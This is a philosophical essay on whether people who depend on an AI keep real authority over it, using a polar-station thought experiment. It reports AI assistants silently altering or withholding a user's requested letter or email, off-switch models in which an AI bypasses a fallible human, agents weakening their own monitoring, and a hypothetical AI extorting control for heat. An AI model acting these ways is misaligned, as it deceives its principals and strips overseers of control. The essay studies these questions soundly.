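The AI can persuade Ana without taking authority from her. If it tells her something true and relevant, she is better informed, and the decision is more fully hers. But its success in persuading her seems to depend more on how much it says than on whether it is right. The programme could partly address this by limiting the AI to fifty words at a time on anything that isn't urgent, and by making it wait before it answers.

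### When the AI carries out something else

A commander who overrules the AI still depends on it to carry out her order. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant changes an order without saying so. 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and worked with an assistant on a letter supporting it. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment.

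Forty-five of the 60 sent the altered letter, and 11 of those said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Seven of the 60 sent a genuine cancellation, compared with 53 of 60 when the assistant did as asked. Participants who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent anything, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

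The other 34 people who sent the altered letter said they now preferred to suspend the investment. Some may have reached that preference on their own, since 26 of the 60 people with an obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. The assistant followed a script, so the experiment shows how people respond to a substitution but not how often AI makes one. Yang tested that separately with six AI models. Each model helped a founder think through a plan to take a company public. The founder then decided against it and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 attempts, the models wrote the email correctly nine times. They withheld it 45 times, and 36 times they wrote that the company was only pausing or delaying the plan.

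This is a problem for the view that acting together shares authority. The people who sent the altered letter had discussed a plan with the assistant, given it a task and approved the result, which would have looked like good teamwork from the outside. If Ana orders the AI to keep the laboratory at working temperature, but the AI tells the crew to keep the room just above freezing, they may all cooperate smoothly in carrying out the AI's decision. If the AI openly refused, it would slow Ana down, but she would at least know that it disagreed with her.

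### How to tell who decides

The most useful measure is how often the outcome changes because Ana disagrees. This requires a record of what she wanted before the AI made its recommendation, what it recommended, what she signed and what actually happened. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures part of this by counting how often people accept AI advice that differs from their own first decision, with separate counts for right and wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the advice along with the advertisement, so nobody knows how many of those who agreed with the AI would have reached the same answer alone. A record of Ana's first view would also show when the AI had talked her out of it.

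The total by itself can mislead. Suppose again that Ana can check 55 disagreements over the winter and that the AI is right in 46 of them. If she wins nine of the 55, she may have used her final say perfectly, overruling the AI in exactly the nine cases where it was wrong. If she chose the nine at random, she would have corrected one or two of its mistakes and added seven or eight of her own. She wins 16% of the disagreements either way, so the record has to show which ones.

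Even that would not show whether the commander chooses to defer or has no alternative. If she sometimes acts on her own view to test the AI's forecasts, the same trials can settle this, as long as the crew check the results with their own thermometers. If the rooms reach the temperature she ordered every time, she usually defers by choice and keeps real authority, even in a winter when she seldom uses it. If the AI delays, reinterprets the order or produces a new forecast, the standing orders give her a final say that she doesn't have in practice.

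We can't answer this question from the experiments on overruling and persuasion, because their participants did not depend on the AI for anything they needed to live. The experiments provide little evidence about the views based on unchecked power or mutual need. A republican would not accept even a perfect result from Ana's trials, since the AI could still refuse later.

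## Whether someone who depends on an AI can consent to its power

Some eighteenth-century political writers held that anyone who went on living in a country had tacitly consented to its government. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. He argued that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

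By July, Ana is in much the same position as the sleeper. Her only other shelter would stay warm for only ten days, so staying in the building the AI heats is no evidence that she accepts its power. Unlike the sleeper, though, she applied for the post, read the standing orders and flew in knowing what they required. This makes her more like another of Hume's examples, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, whose tacit consent Hume considered the truest kind. Her case is hard because she was free to refuse the arrangement when she agreed to it but can no longer refuse it.

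Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but he thought governments almost never had it, so their authority usually had to rest on something else. A follower of Raz could likewise hold that the AI's orders about pumps can have authority without Ana's consent. But consent is harder to do without for acts that would wrong Ana if she hadn't agreed to them, such as letting her cabin go cold or reading her letters home.

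### What valid consent needs

Medical ethics requires consent to be informed, competent and voluntary, and valid consent usually also requires a way to withdraw. The AI knows more than Ana, which mainly makes it harder for her consent to be informed. Her dependence on the AI makes it harder for her to consent freely or to withdraw later.

A patient can consent to an operation without understanding anaesthetics, as long as she knows roughly what the surgeon will do, what could go wrong and what else she could choose. Similarly, Ana needs to know which rooms the AI may cool, how far and for how long, but not how it balances the boilers. The AI's greater knowledge becomes a problem when it is her only source for these facts, or when it steers her by how it presents them. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) argues that a nudge undermines a patient's consent if and only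 if it cannot be justified to her. By that test, the AI could put the safest plan at the top of the list so that a tired reader would not miss it, but it could not wait until Ana was exhausted to ask her to sign.

Competence is less of an obstacle to consent. The AI's greater knowledge does not make Ana incompetent, just as a surgeon's does not make a patient incompetent. Months of darkness and bad sleep might make her incompetent, at least for complicated decisions, which is a reason to settle those before the winter.

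*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) proposes a model of consent for teams of people and AI agents that makes withdrawal explicit. Each permission specifies who gives it, who receives it, what action it allows and what the receiver must achieve. It ends when it expires, the parties withdraw their agreement, the receiver achieves the goal, or someone breaks the terms. An AI that kept a record of these permissions could tell that Ana's permission to cool her cabin had expired at the end of June. But the end of the permission would not give her control of the valve. If she withdrew her consent, the AI could still ignore her and keep the cabin cold, although doing so would wrong her.

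### Having no acceptable alternative

Philosophers disagree most about voluntariness. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, even if she is free to do otherwise. Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) recounts two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her choice is not voluntary. Wendy lives in a city with an impenetrable fence around it. She is not free to leave, but she stays because she likes the place, so her choice is voluntary.

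Whether an option is acceptable depends on an objective standard, probably well-being. Colburn points out that if it depended on the person's own opinion, a guest who regarded champagne as the only acceptable drink could deny that he drank it voluntarily.

On this definition, whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's reasons, and therefore on her beliefs. In Colburn's example, a robber points an empty gun at a bank manager called Hilda, who believes it is loaded and opens the safe. She had an acceptable alternative, but she acted because she thought she had none, so her choice was not voluntary. Likewise, if the AI tells Ana that the fuel is nearly gone, and she closes the laboratory because she thinks the crew will otherwise freeze, her choice is not voluntary even if the tanks are half full. An AI that controls the gauges can therefore deprive her of a voluntary choice without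 changing the fuel supply.

People can also be wrong about their own abilities. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* raises this worry about trials that offer heroin to people addicted to it. Even those who could resist the drug may believe they cannot abstain, which could make their consent less voluntary. If Ana had let the AI run everything since February, she might wrongly come to believe that her crew could not manage the boilers for a week, and agree to the AI's terms for that reason.

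Wendy's case shows that dependence does not always prevent voluntary agreement on this account. If Ana would have chosen the AI's heating plan even with aircraft landing every day, she accepts it voluntarily in July. Colburn allows for more voluntary agreement, since he would call a choice non-voluntary only if the person made it solely to avoid serious harm to herself or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. On his view, if Ana accepts the rationing partly because she thinks it is fair to the mechanics, she accepts it voluntarily. In her reply to Colburn, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts his point about beliefs but thinks that the moral character of a person's options should also affect whether she chooses voluntarily. Either version is hard to apply, since Ana herself may not know whether she agreed out of fairness or out of fear of the hut.

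### Wrongful pressure

Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, offers a different test, which he developed to explain why American courts treat most plea bargains as voluntary. On this test, a person's agreement is involuntary only if someone compels her to agree and it is wrong for him to do so. A gunman who demands money meets both conditions. Suppose instead that a patient sues a doctor for $1 million, and the doctor offers $200,000 to settle and threatens a long trial if she refuses. She may feel she has no choice but to accept, but her agreement is still voluntary because it isn't wrong for the doctor to make that offer. Wertheimer adds that a proposal can't be wrong merely because it leaves someone no choice, since the second condition would then add nothing to the first.

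Wertheimer (2014), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, applies similar reasoning to medical research. He describes a trial that paid volunteers $3,000 to take an experimental vaccine, drink a solution containing cholera and spend 12 days in hospital. In a survey of people who review the ethics of such studies, 82% agreed that a payment is coercive if it makes participants feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. Wertheimer calls this view attractive but mistaken, since nobody thinks a patient's consent to surgery is invalid just because she would otherwise die.

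The two accounts agree about some of the decisions Ana might face and disagree about others.

| Ana's agreement | Olsaretti | Wertheimer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the winter, she has another job offer but accepts the station's terms | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| In July, fuel runs short through nobody's fault, and she accepts a colder cabin only because the alternative is the hut | Not voluntary | Voluntary |
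| In July, the AI threatens to cut off heat it owes her unless she gives it control of the food stores | Not voluntary | Not voluntary |

On the second case, Wertheimer seems right that the AI may act on her agreement. If a lack of alternatives always made permission worthless, no surgeon could rely on the consent of a dying patient. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* similarly argues that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they would never have wanted. (Bratman's condition for cooperation also excludes only coercion.)

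But Olsaretti is mainly concerned with responsibility. She holds that people should bear the costs of their choices only if they made them voluntarily. The two positions are therefore compatible. Ana's agreement may permit the AI to cool her cabin, but if she gets frostbite, the programme can't refuse to compensate her on the ground that she chose the cold. Rita Leggett's agreement could likewise have permitted the removal of her implant without excusing anyone who owed her continued support.

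### Who created the dependence

Wertheimer's test depends on what the AI or the programme owes Ana. Enoch (2024) gives an example in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*. A drug company that charges for a life-saving medicine does not necessarily coerce its customers, but someone who steals the medicine from a patient and then sells it back to her coerces her, because it was already hers. If the programme promised to heat the station, an AI that demanded new powers in return for heat would be like the thief, because Ana was already owed the heat.

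The programme may have done wrong even if the AI has not. Nobody is to blame for the polar winter, but the programme removed most of the manual controls. Suppose it did so without telling the crew. In July the AI proposes a fair way to ration the heat, and Ana accepts because she can no longer work the valves by hand.

Enoch mainly discusses agreement under pressure from a third party. A man who hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened to beat him up still owes the bodyguard his fee. Enoch explains such cases by arguing that people always consent to one thing rather than to some alternative. At the station, Ana has agreed to rationing by the AI rather than ten days in the hut, but she has not agreed to it rather than keeping the manual controls. The AI may therefore act on her agreement, but the programme can't cite it as proof that she accepted the loss of the controls.

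On the view that authority lies with whoever controls the AI, the AI is only the programme's instrument. The comparison with the bodyguard is then too favourable to the station, because the bodyguard would be working for the thug.

Even valid consent may leave a person less free. Bioethics Today's *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* describes Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett's argument that paying research participants can sometimes lead them to subordinate their own purposes to the researchers' without invalidating their consent. Millum and Garnett call this "coercion as subjection". A republican could accept everything Wertheimer claims about Ana's agreement to the rationing and similarly object that she spent the winter serving the AI's plans, even if she permitted each thing it did.

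### One act, a standing arrangement and an irrevocable power

Consent to a single act is the easiest to assess. If the AI asks to let Ana's cabin fall to twelve degrees tonight, she knows what she is permitting, and the cold will be over by morning. But an AI could not run a station if it had to ask about every valve, so Ana will mostly agree to standing arrangements that let it act without asking again.

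Such arrangements can be valid even when they include influence that would otherwise be improper. *Choosing how to decide* proposes letting patients near the end of life choose a form of shared decision-making in which the clinician recommends options and nudges the patient. The clinician would first explain how the techniques work. The patient's consent would then make the influence acceptable, just as consent distinguishes surgery from assault. Ana could similarly agree to let the AI argue hard for its plans, if someone had first told her how much of its persuasiveness comes from the quantity of what it writes.

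The difficulty with a standing arrangement is knowing what it covers. Apeiron gives the example of a person who lets an AI agent send meeting invitations for her and lets other agents forward them. One agent invites somebody she doesn't want there. It is unclear whether she gave up the right to decide who comes or only the chore of writing to them. If Ana lets the AI "manage the fuel", it is also unclear whether she has let it close the laboratory.

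An irrevocable power raises a more serious problem. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill says society normally leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in that one act. His remaining a slave is not evidence that he finds slavery endurable, because he cannot leave.

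Mill thought these reasons applied well beyond slavery, but he accepted that people constantly have to consent to some limits on their freedom. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. Ana's contract easily passes that test, because it lasts eight months and she can then fly home and never work with the AI again.

A decision to hand power to a superintelligence that nobody could later overrule would fail this test, because it would have no end date and would bind people not yet born. Hume made the second point against the theory that governments get their authority from an ancient contract, which assumed that parents could consent on behalf of their children forever. Even a unanimous vote today would therefore not count as the consent of everyone who had to live under the AI. A defender of the handover would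 need another justification, such as the good the AI would do, which is the kind of reason Luck gives.

### Whether an early agreement still binds

Suppose that in February, when she could have taken another job, Ana agreed to let the AI ration heat whenever the fuel fell below a certain level. In July it does so, and she objects.

There is a good case for holding her to the agreement, since she made it when she could refuse and other people have relied on it. Mill argues that someone who encourages others to plan around her conduct acquires obligations to them, which she can't ignore even if other considerations may outweigh them. The mechanics may have agreed to come with a smaller fuel store because everyone had accepted rationing. If each crew member could withdraw in the first cold week, the agreement would fail just when they needed it.

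Still, the February agreement binds Ana only within limits. Mill did not think such obligations require people to keep a contract no matter how unhappy it makes them. Ana also agreed only to what she understood before she had spent a day under the AI's control. If the programme replaces the AI in June, or the antenna fails and she can no longer appeal, the arrangement is no longer the one she accepted.

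Whether she should be free to withdraw her consent also depends on what she consented to. The agreement can bind her to a fair share of the heat rationing, since refusing it would leave the others colder, without giving the AI general permission to run her life. She should be able to stop the AI from reading her letters home at any time, whatever she signed, because that would normally harm nobody.

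### What people hand over to Claude

Most people who rely on an AI never sign anything, so how they use it is the nearest thing to evidence of their consent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI site. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

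They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really believe that, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Each would disempower her, even if she could still find out the facts and write her own comment.

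Since a transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, as when the AI confirmed a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would mean 76,000 such conversations daily if there were 100 million a day. The severe forms of the other two were rarer. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in fewer than 1% of those about software.

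Some users treated the AI as an authority over their daily lives. They asked it for permission with phrases such as "can I" and "may I", or told it that it knew better than they did. Some called it "Master", although a few of these conversations were role-play. Among people who relied on it heavily, one group asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Others sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written and regretted it at once, and some of them said "It wasn't me."

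Sharma and colleagues caution that deference is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone authority over them. A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what she knows about her illness. This control could disempower her, but whether it harms her depends on how the doctor uses it. Sharma and colleagues consider deference a problem when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the person's values. They think the risk is greater when people have not given informed consent or lack adequate safeguards.

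The study's definition also leaves out much of what worries republicans. Under it, even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts from her own values. By that standard, Ana would not be disempowered in July if she could read the gauges and chose sensibly between a cold cabin and the hut. The study is therefore more informative about the gap in knowledge than about dependence, especially since most Claude users could stop using Claude without losing a necessity such as heat.

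### Why approval is weak evidence

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A company might conclude from these ratings that its users had accepted the AI's influence.

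But people usually approve of something after it happens, whereas consent has to come first. A woman may be delighted to find that her neighbour has painted her fence while she was away, though she never gave permission.

Approval can also depend on not knowing what went wrong, since people can only mark an AI down for harm they have noticed. Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief got more approval than average. Those with signs that a user had acted against her values, which often included expressions of regret, got much less. The ratings are also limited because few users leave them, each applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

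Approval from someone in Ana's position is even weaker evidence. Hume observed that people who first obey a conqueror out of fear come to regard his family as their lawful rulers simply because time has passed. If the whole crew praised the AI in August, they might have consented to its power, but they might also have been used to it or afraid of the hut.

A defender of the AI can reply that people often have good reason to defer to it. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. The car buyers who overruled an AI too often would have done better if they had always obeyed it. Someone who lets an AI choose her train so that she can spend the morning with her children has not lost control of her life. Telling satisfied people that their satisfaction doesn't count is also somewhat paternalistic. Mill treated voluntary choices as evidence of what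 is good for the person who makes them.

This reply is strong where people can check how well the AI performs, but much weaker for relationships, where the potential for disempowerment was highest. When an AI that has heard one side of a quarrel calls someone's partner "toxic", no later measurement will show whether it was right. The reply also assumes that the person chose to defer. A user who asks whether to shower or eat first because she can no longer decide has not compared the AI's judgment with her own and found it better.

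### Asking while refusal is affordable

The best time to ask for Ana's consent is before the last aircraft leaves. The programme could run the station under the AI for two weeks while flights continued, so that she and the crew had some experience to judge by. A person, not the AI, should then explain what the AI may do without asking, what it may never do, and which manual controls the programme has removed. Anyone who refused could fly home. The programme would have to pay for the flight and most of the lost wages, because a mechanic who would lose her house if she turned down the winter job has little more choice than she would have in July, after flights have stopped.

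The agreement should expire when aircraft return, and the AI should need a new one for the next winter. The crew's silence should not count as renewal. If the programme replaced the AI in midwinter, the replacement should have only the limited powers that apply when contact with home fails, until someone could ask the crew for consent again under better conditions. Any power the AI gained in an emergency should lapse in the spring unless the crew confirmed it then.

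Ordinary users could have something similar with less effort. Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could check in with people periodically, and that standard comparisons of the values different models express would help people choose between them. A check-in would be most useful when the person was not in crisis and had other help available, because in a crisis she might agree to anything that kept the conversation going.

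Even the best consent procedure has trouble when people share a building. If seven of Ana's crew accept the AI and the eighth does not, the programme can't heat his cabin separately, because there is no separate system for it. It can offer him a seat on the last flight. If he stays because he needs the work, he will spend the winter under a power that only the other seven accepted.

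## Whether being able to stop or leave is enough

A mechanic who never accepted the AI's power might still be content to live under it if he or Ana could end it at any time. Ana can veto a single plan, such as closing the laboratory. She can also move the crew to the hut or switch the AI off, which would soon force the same move because the main building would be too cold to live in without the AI.

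Someone who thinks being able to stop or leave is enough can point to most of the authority that free adults accept. An employee has no vote on her company's plans, but she can resign, and a company that treats people badly has trouble keeping them. This defence works well where leaving is easy. At the station, how well it works depends on whether the AI would let Ana use the switch and how she would live afterwards.

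### Why a helpful AI would leave its switch alone

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would let a person switch it off anyway. The robot in their model aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take a particular action at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

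Suppose the station's AI is considering closing the laboratory wing. There is a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to Ana and a 40% chance that it would be worth −8, because it would ruin an experiment. Ana knows which, and the AI doesn't. Switching the AI off is worth 0. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-8) = 2.8$$

If the AI waits and Ana judges perfectly, she allows the closure when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 6. Since the AI wants what is best for her, it gains 3.2 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

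But Ana makes mistakes. If she judges rightly with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$6q - 3.2(1-q)$$

At 60% accuracy that is 2.32, less than 2.8, so an AI that cared only about her welfare would do better to bypass her. The break-even accuracy is about 65%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error.

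Waiting for an answer must also do little harm. If a pipe does 3.2 worth of damage while the AI waits for Ana to wake up, waiting isn't worthwhile even if her judgment is perfect. Designers could make the AI defer more often by making it doubt itself more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubt makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

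The model gives a good reason to build AIs that are unsure what people want. It is a weaker basis for shared authority, because Ana keeps her switch only while the AI rates her judgment highly enough, which puts the AI in the position of Pettit's doorkeeper. A switch that the AI could not disable would be hers whatever the AI thought of her judgment, but she would sometimes use it to stop the AI when it was right.

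### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original model also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code will work on. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

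| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has the new system** | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks first, her best response is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which averages 1. They do better if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system, which averages 1.75. The best policy therefore runs code without asking her half the time, even though they have exactly the same goals and she makes no mistakes.

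Garber and colleagues also show that if the human has all the AI's information, the AI can always defer to her, and that if the AI has all of hers, it never needs to. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can mean that the AI defers to her less often under the best policy. So giving Ana her own gauges would not necessarily make the AI consult her more, though it would still help her check what the AI reports.

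To give Ana a say, a programme could require the AI to ask her every time. In the file example, that would lower the average payoff by 0.75. The model treats this as pure loss because it counts only outcomes and gives no value to her having a part in the decision.

### What dependence does to the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0. This is harmless in their mathematics, where only differences between outcomes matter, but it can obscure what happens to the person once the machine is off. Suppose that switching off the AI would leave Ana worse off by 20, because she and the crew would then have ten days in the hut. She knows that closing the laboratory would leave her worse off by 8, but she allows it because switching off the AI would be worse.

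The table shows how the same decision changes depending on how much is lost by switching off. The last column shows how accurate Ana must be for the AI to do better by waiting for her than by acting at once.

| Cost to Ana of switching off | What she does about the harmful plan | Value of waiting if she judges perfectly | Accuracy she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops it | 6 | More than 65% |
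| 5 | Stops it | 4 | More than 88% |
| 20 | Allows it | 2.8 | Waiting never does better |

In the bottom row, the AI has no reason to disable the switch, because Ana will never use it against this plan. The AI could ask her permission every time and always get it. Ana therefore has formal authority but not real authority. She already understands the plan perfectly, so she needs a better alternative to accepting it, not more information.

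The middle row is less obvious. When switching off loses 5, stopping a good plan by mistake loses 15 instead of 10, and stopping a bad one saves only 3 instead of 8. Ana therefore has to be a much better judge before a well-meaning AI has reason to wait for her. Dependence makes her less willing to use the switch and gives the AI a better argument for taking it away.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

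The pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were formally in command and had a working switch that could stop the software from pushing the nose down, but they still lost control. The software, MCAS, was ordinary flight-control software, not AI. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. If a sensor showed too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

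Pilots could reverse this with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. They could also use two cut-out switches, which disconnected MCAS from the stabilizer's motor. The cut-out switches also disconnected the pilots' electric switches, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigators. The pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

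A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. Their captain turned off the power with the cut-out switches, turned it back on, and cut it again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew flew the rest of the way with the hand wheel and landed.

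An Ethiopian Airlines crew also used the cut-out switches, on 10 March 2019, but all 157 people on their flight died. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after take-off, the left sensor starts to give false readings |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds |
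| 05:40:22 | MCAS starts again, and the captain counters it with his electric switches |
| About 05:40:38 | The crew use the cut-out switches |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, and the stabilizer does not move |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to adjust the stabilizer by hand and says it is not working |
| By 05:43:11 | The crew have turned the power back on |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down again |
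| 05:43:44 | The recordings end |

The crew used the cut-out switches within about 40 seconds. The switches worked as Boeing had designed them to, but they left the stabilizer where MCAS had moved it, far from its take-off setting, and the crew had to pull on the controls with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) to keep the nose up. The crew could not turn the hand wheel because it took too much force, according to Aviation Safety Network. Turning the power back on restored the pilots' electric switches, but it also reconnected MCAS.

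Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the only probable cause. In BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French investigators accept its role but add that the captain used his electric switches too little and did not reduce thrust, and that the resulting speed helped make the forces on the controls and the hand wheel unmanageable. The NTSB had earlier criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, but the real crews faced several at once. According to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told the Lion Air victims' families that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder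 for crews to respond.

These explanations are compatible. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that the cut-out switches could save an aircraft, and the Ethiopian crew might have survived if they had fully corrected the stabilizer before using them. But a switch that works only if the crew take the right steps in the right order within a minute or so, while alarms are sounding, gives them much less control than their formal command suggests.

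The crashes suggest how Ana could lose control of a station whose AI wishes her no harm. They are not evidence about whether an AI would resist her, since MCAS had no goals and did not resist anyone. Like the pilots' switch, hers cuts off something she needs along with the thing she wants to stop. If the pipes had already burst, using the switch would also be too late to save them. The programme could fix the first problem with a switch that disconnected the AI but left the boilers running on a simple thermostat.

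### Keeping the right to withdraw but losing the way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar argument to whole societies. People who delegate much to AI may keep the right to make decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if these rights no longer offer "a realistic route back", which could happen even while people stayed alive and prosperous. For instance, a parliament might keep the legal power to turn off the AI that ran its country's hospitals long after people had forgotten how to run them.

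The argument is conditional and includes no estimate of how likely this is, but it usefully distinguishes preventing a failure from recovering after one. An off switch is a way to prevent failure, while the hut is for recovery, which people have to prepare for before anything goes wrong.

Even prevention takes more than a switch. Chin and colleagues explain that to be in control, a person needs to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough strength and time to overcome whatever gets in the way. The Ethiopian pilots sensed the problem and decided to act, but they lacked the strength to turn the wheel and soon ran out of time. Ana can intervene with her switch, but it doesn't help her know when she should. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring, so people cannot assume that they will always notice when an AI needs stopping.

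The debate about autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) write that besides having a right to operate the system, people must understand how it makes decisions, have time to make an informed choice, and be able to change the outcome. By this standard, Ana has little control over the heating in July, since she can only choose whether to have any.

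### What the programme could give Ana

The programme could make her less dependent in several ways, and each has a price.

| Remedy | What it does for Ana | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | Makes switching off survivable, and tells her for how long | Fuel, time, and some cold nights |
| Retained skills | Lets the crew run the boilers themselves | Regular practice, and less efficient heating on those days |
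| Divided control of infrastructure | Lets her refuse a plan without risking the heat where she sleeps | Duplicate equipment, and reserves that are harder to share |
| Second supplier | Gives her another system to turn to | A second installation, which may share the first one's faults |

A fallback that had to last until the first aircraft would be expensive. In a winter of 240 days, ten days of heat are enough only if Ana leaves after day 230. Sixty days would cover the last quarter of the winter, and she would need almost a second station to be able to leave at any time. But the hut's heat doesn't have to last until spring if the crew can use the time to get the main boilers going by hand. Ten days are enough if that takes a week but not if it takes two, and nobody will know how long it takes until the crew have tried it.

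The first full trial should take place while aircraft can still bring more fuel, because a long trial in midwinter would use up the reserve the crew were testing. After that, a three-hour drill each month would use about one of the reserve's ten days over the winter. The drills should also avoid Boeing's mistake of testing people under easier conditions than they will face. They could take place in the dark, with the AI's screens off and two gauges giving different readings.

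The hut is far more useful to a crew that has kept its skills, but only if the programme puts back the manual controls it removed. If eight people each practised for half a day a week, the station would lose four working days of research. That is a lot for an emergency that may never come, and the crew will be tempted to skip practice after a few quiet months. Two or three people could practise instead, but the others would then depend on them.

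Divided control would probably help Ana most, because she could use it without abandoning the building. Suppose the crew run one boiler for the living quarters from its own fuel tank, and the AI runs everything else. Ana might then lose 5 instead of 20 by switching the AI off, so she would refuse the plan that makes her lose 8. The boiler needs its own tank because the AI could otherwise still leave her cold by burning the fuel elsewhere. But the AI could no longer move heat freely between the living quarters and the rest of the building when a pipe froze. Whoever held the valve for the living quarters would also gain power over everyone who slept there, so Ana should not hold it alone.

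A second AI from another company would help only if it were at the station before winter and could take over the boilers within hours. If it read the same gauges, it could make the same mistakes. It might also be a poor substitute, as many people found when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Ana would still depend on a machine to keep warm, though no longer on a particular one.

### How each view judges a tested fallback

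Suppose the programme does all it reasonably can, so that the crew have lived in the hut for a week and know how to get from there to running the main boilers by hand.

A republican would count this fallback as a real gain in freedom, because the AI can now treat Ana badly only up to the point where she would rather leave. Short of that point, it can still treat her as it likes, and she has no say. If leaving would set her back by 5, she will put up with any treatment that sets her back by 4. A republican would also ask who can turn off the AI. If only Ana can, she can send seven unwilling people to a freezing hut, so the crew need some control over her as well.

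A follower of Raz would say that the fallback does not change the AI's authority, which depends on whether she does better by obeying it. But the fallback does help her find out, because a week of running the boilers by hand shows how the station performs without the AI. The AI's own reports could never establish that. The same follower would worry that she might leave when she should stay. If she is right about whether to leave only 60% of the time, an easy exit could make her worse off.

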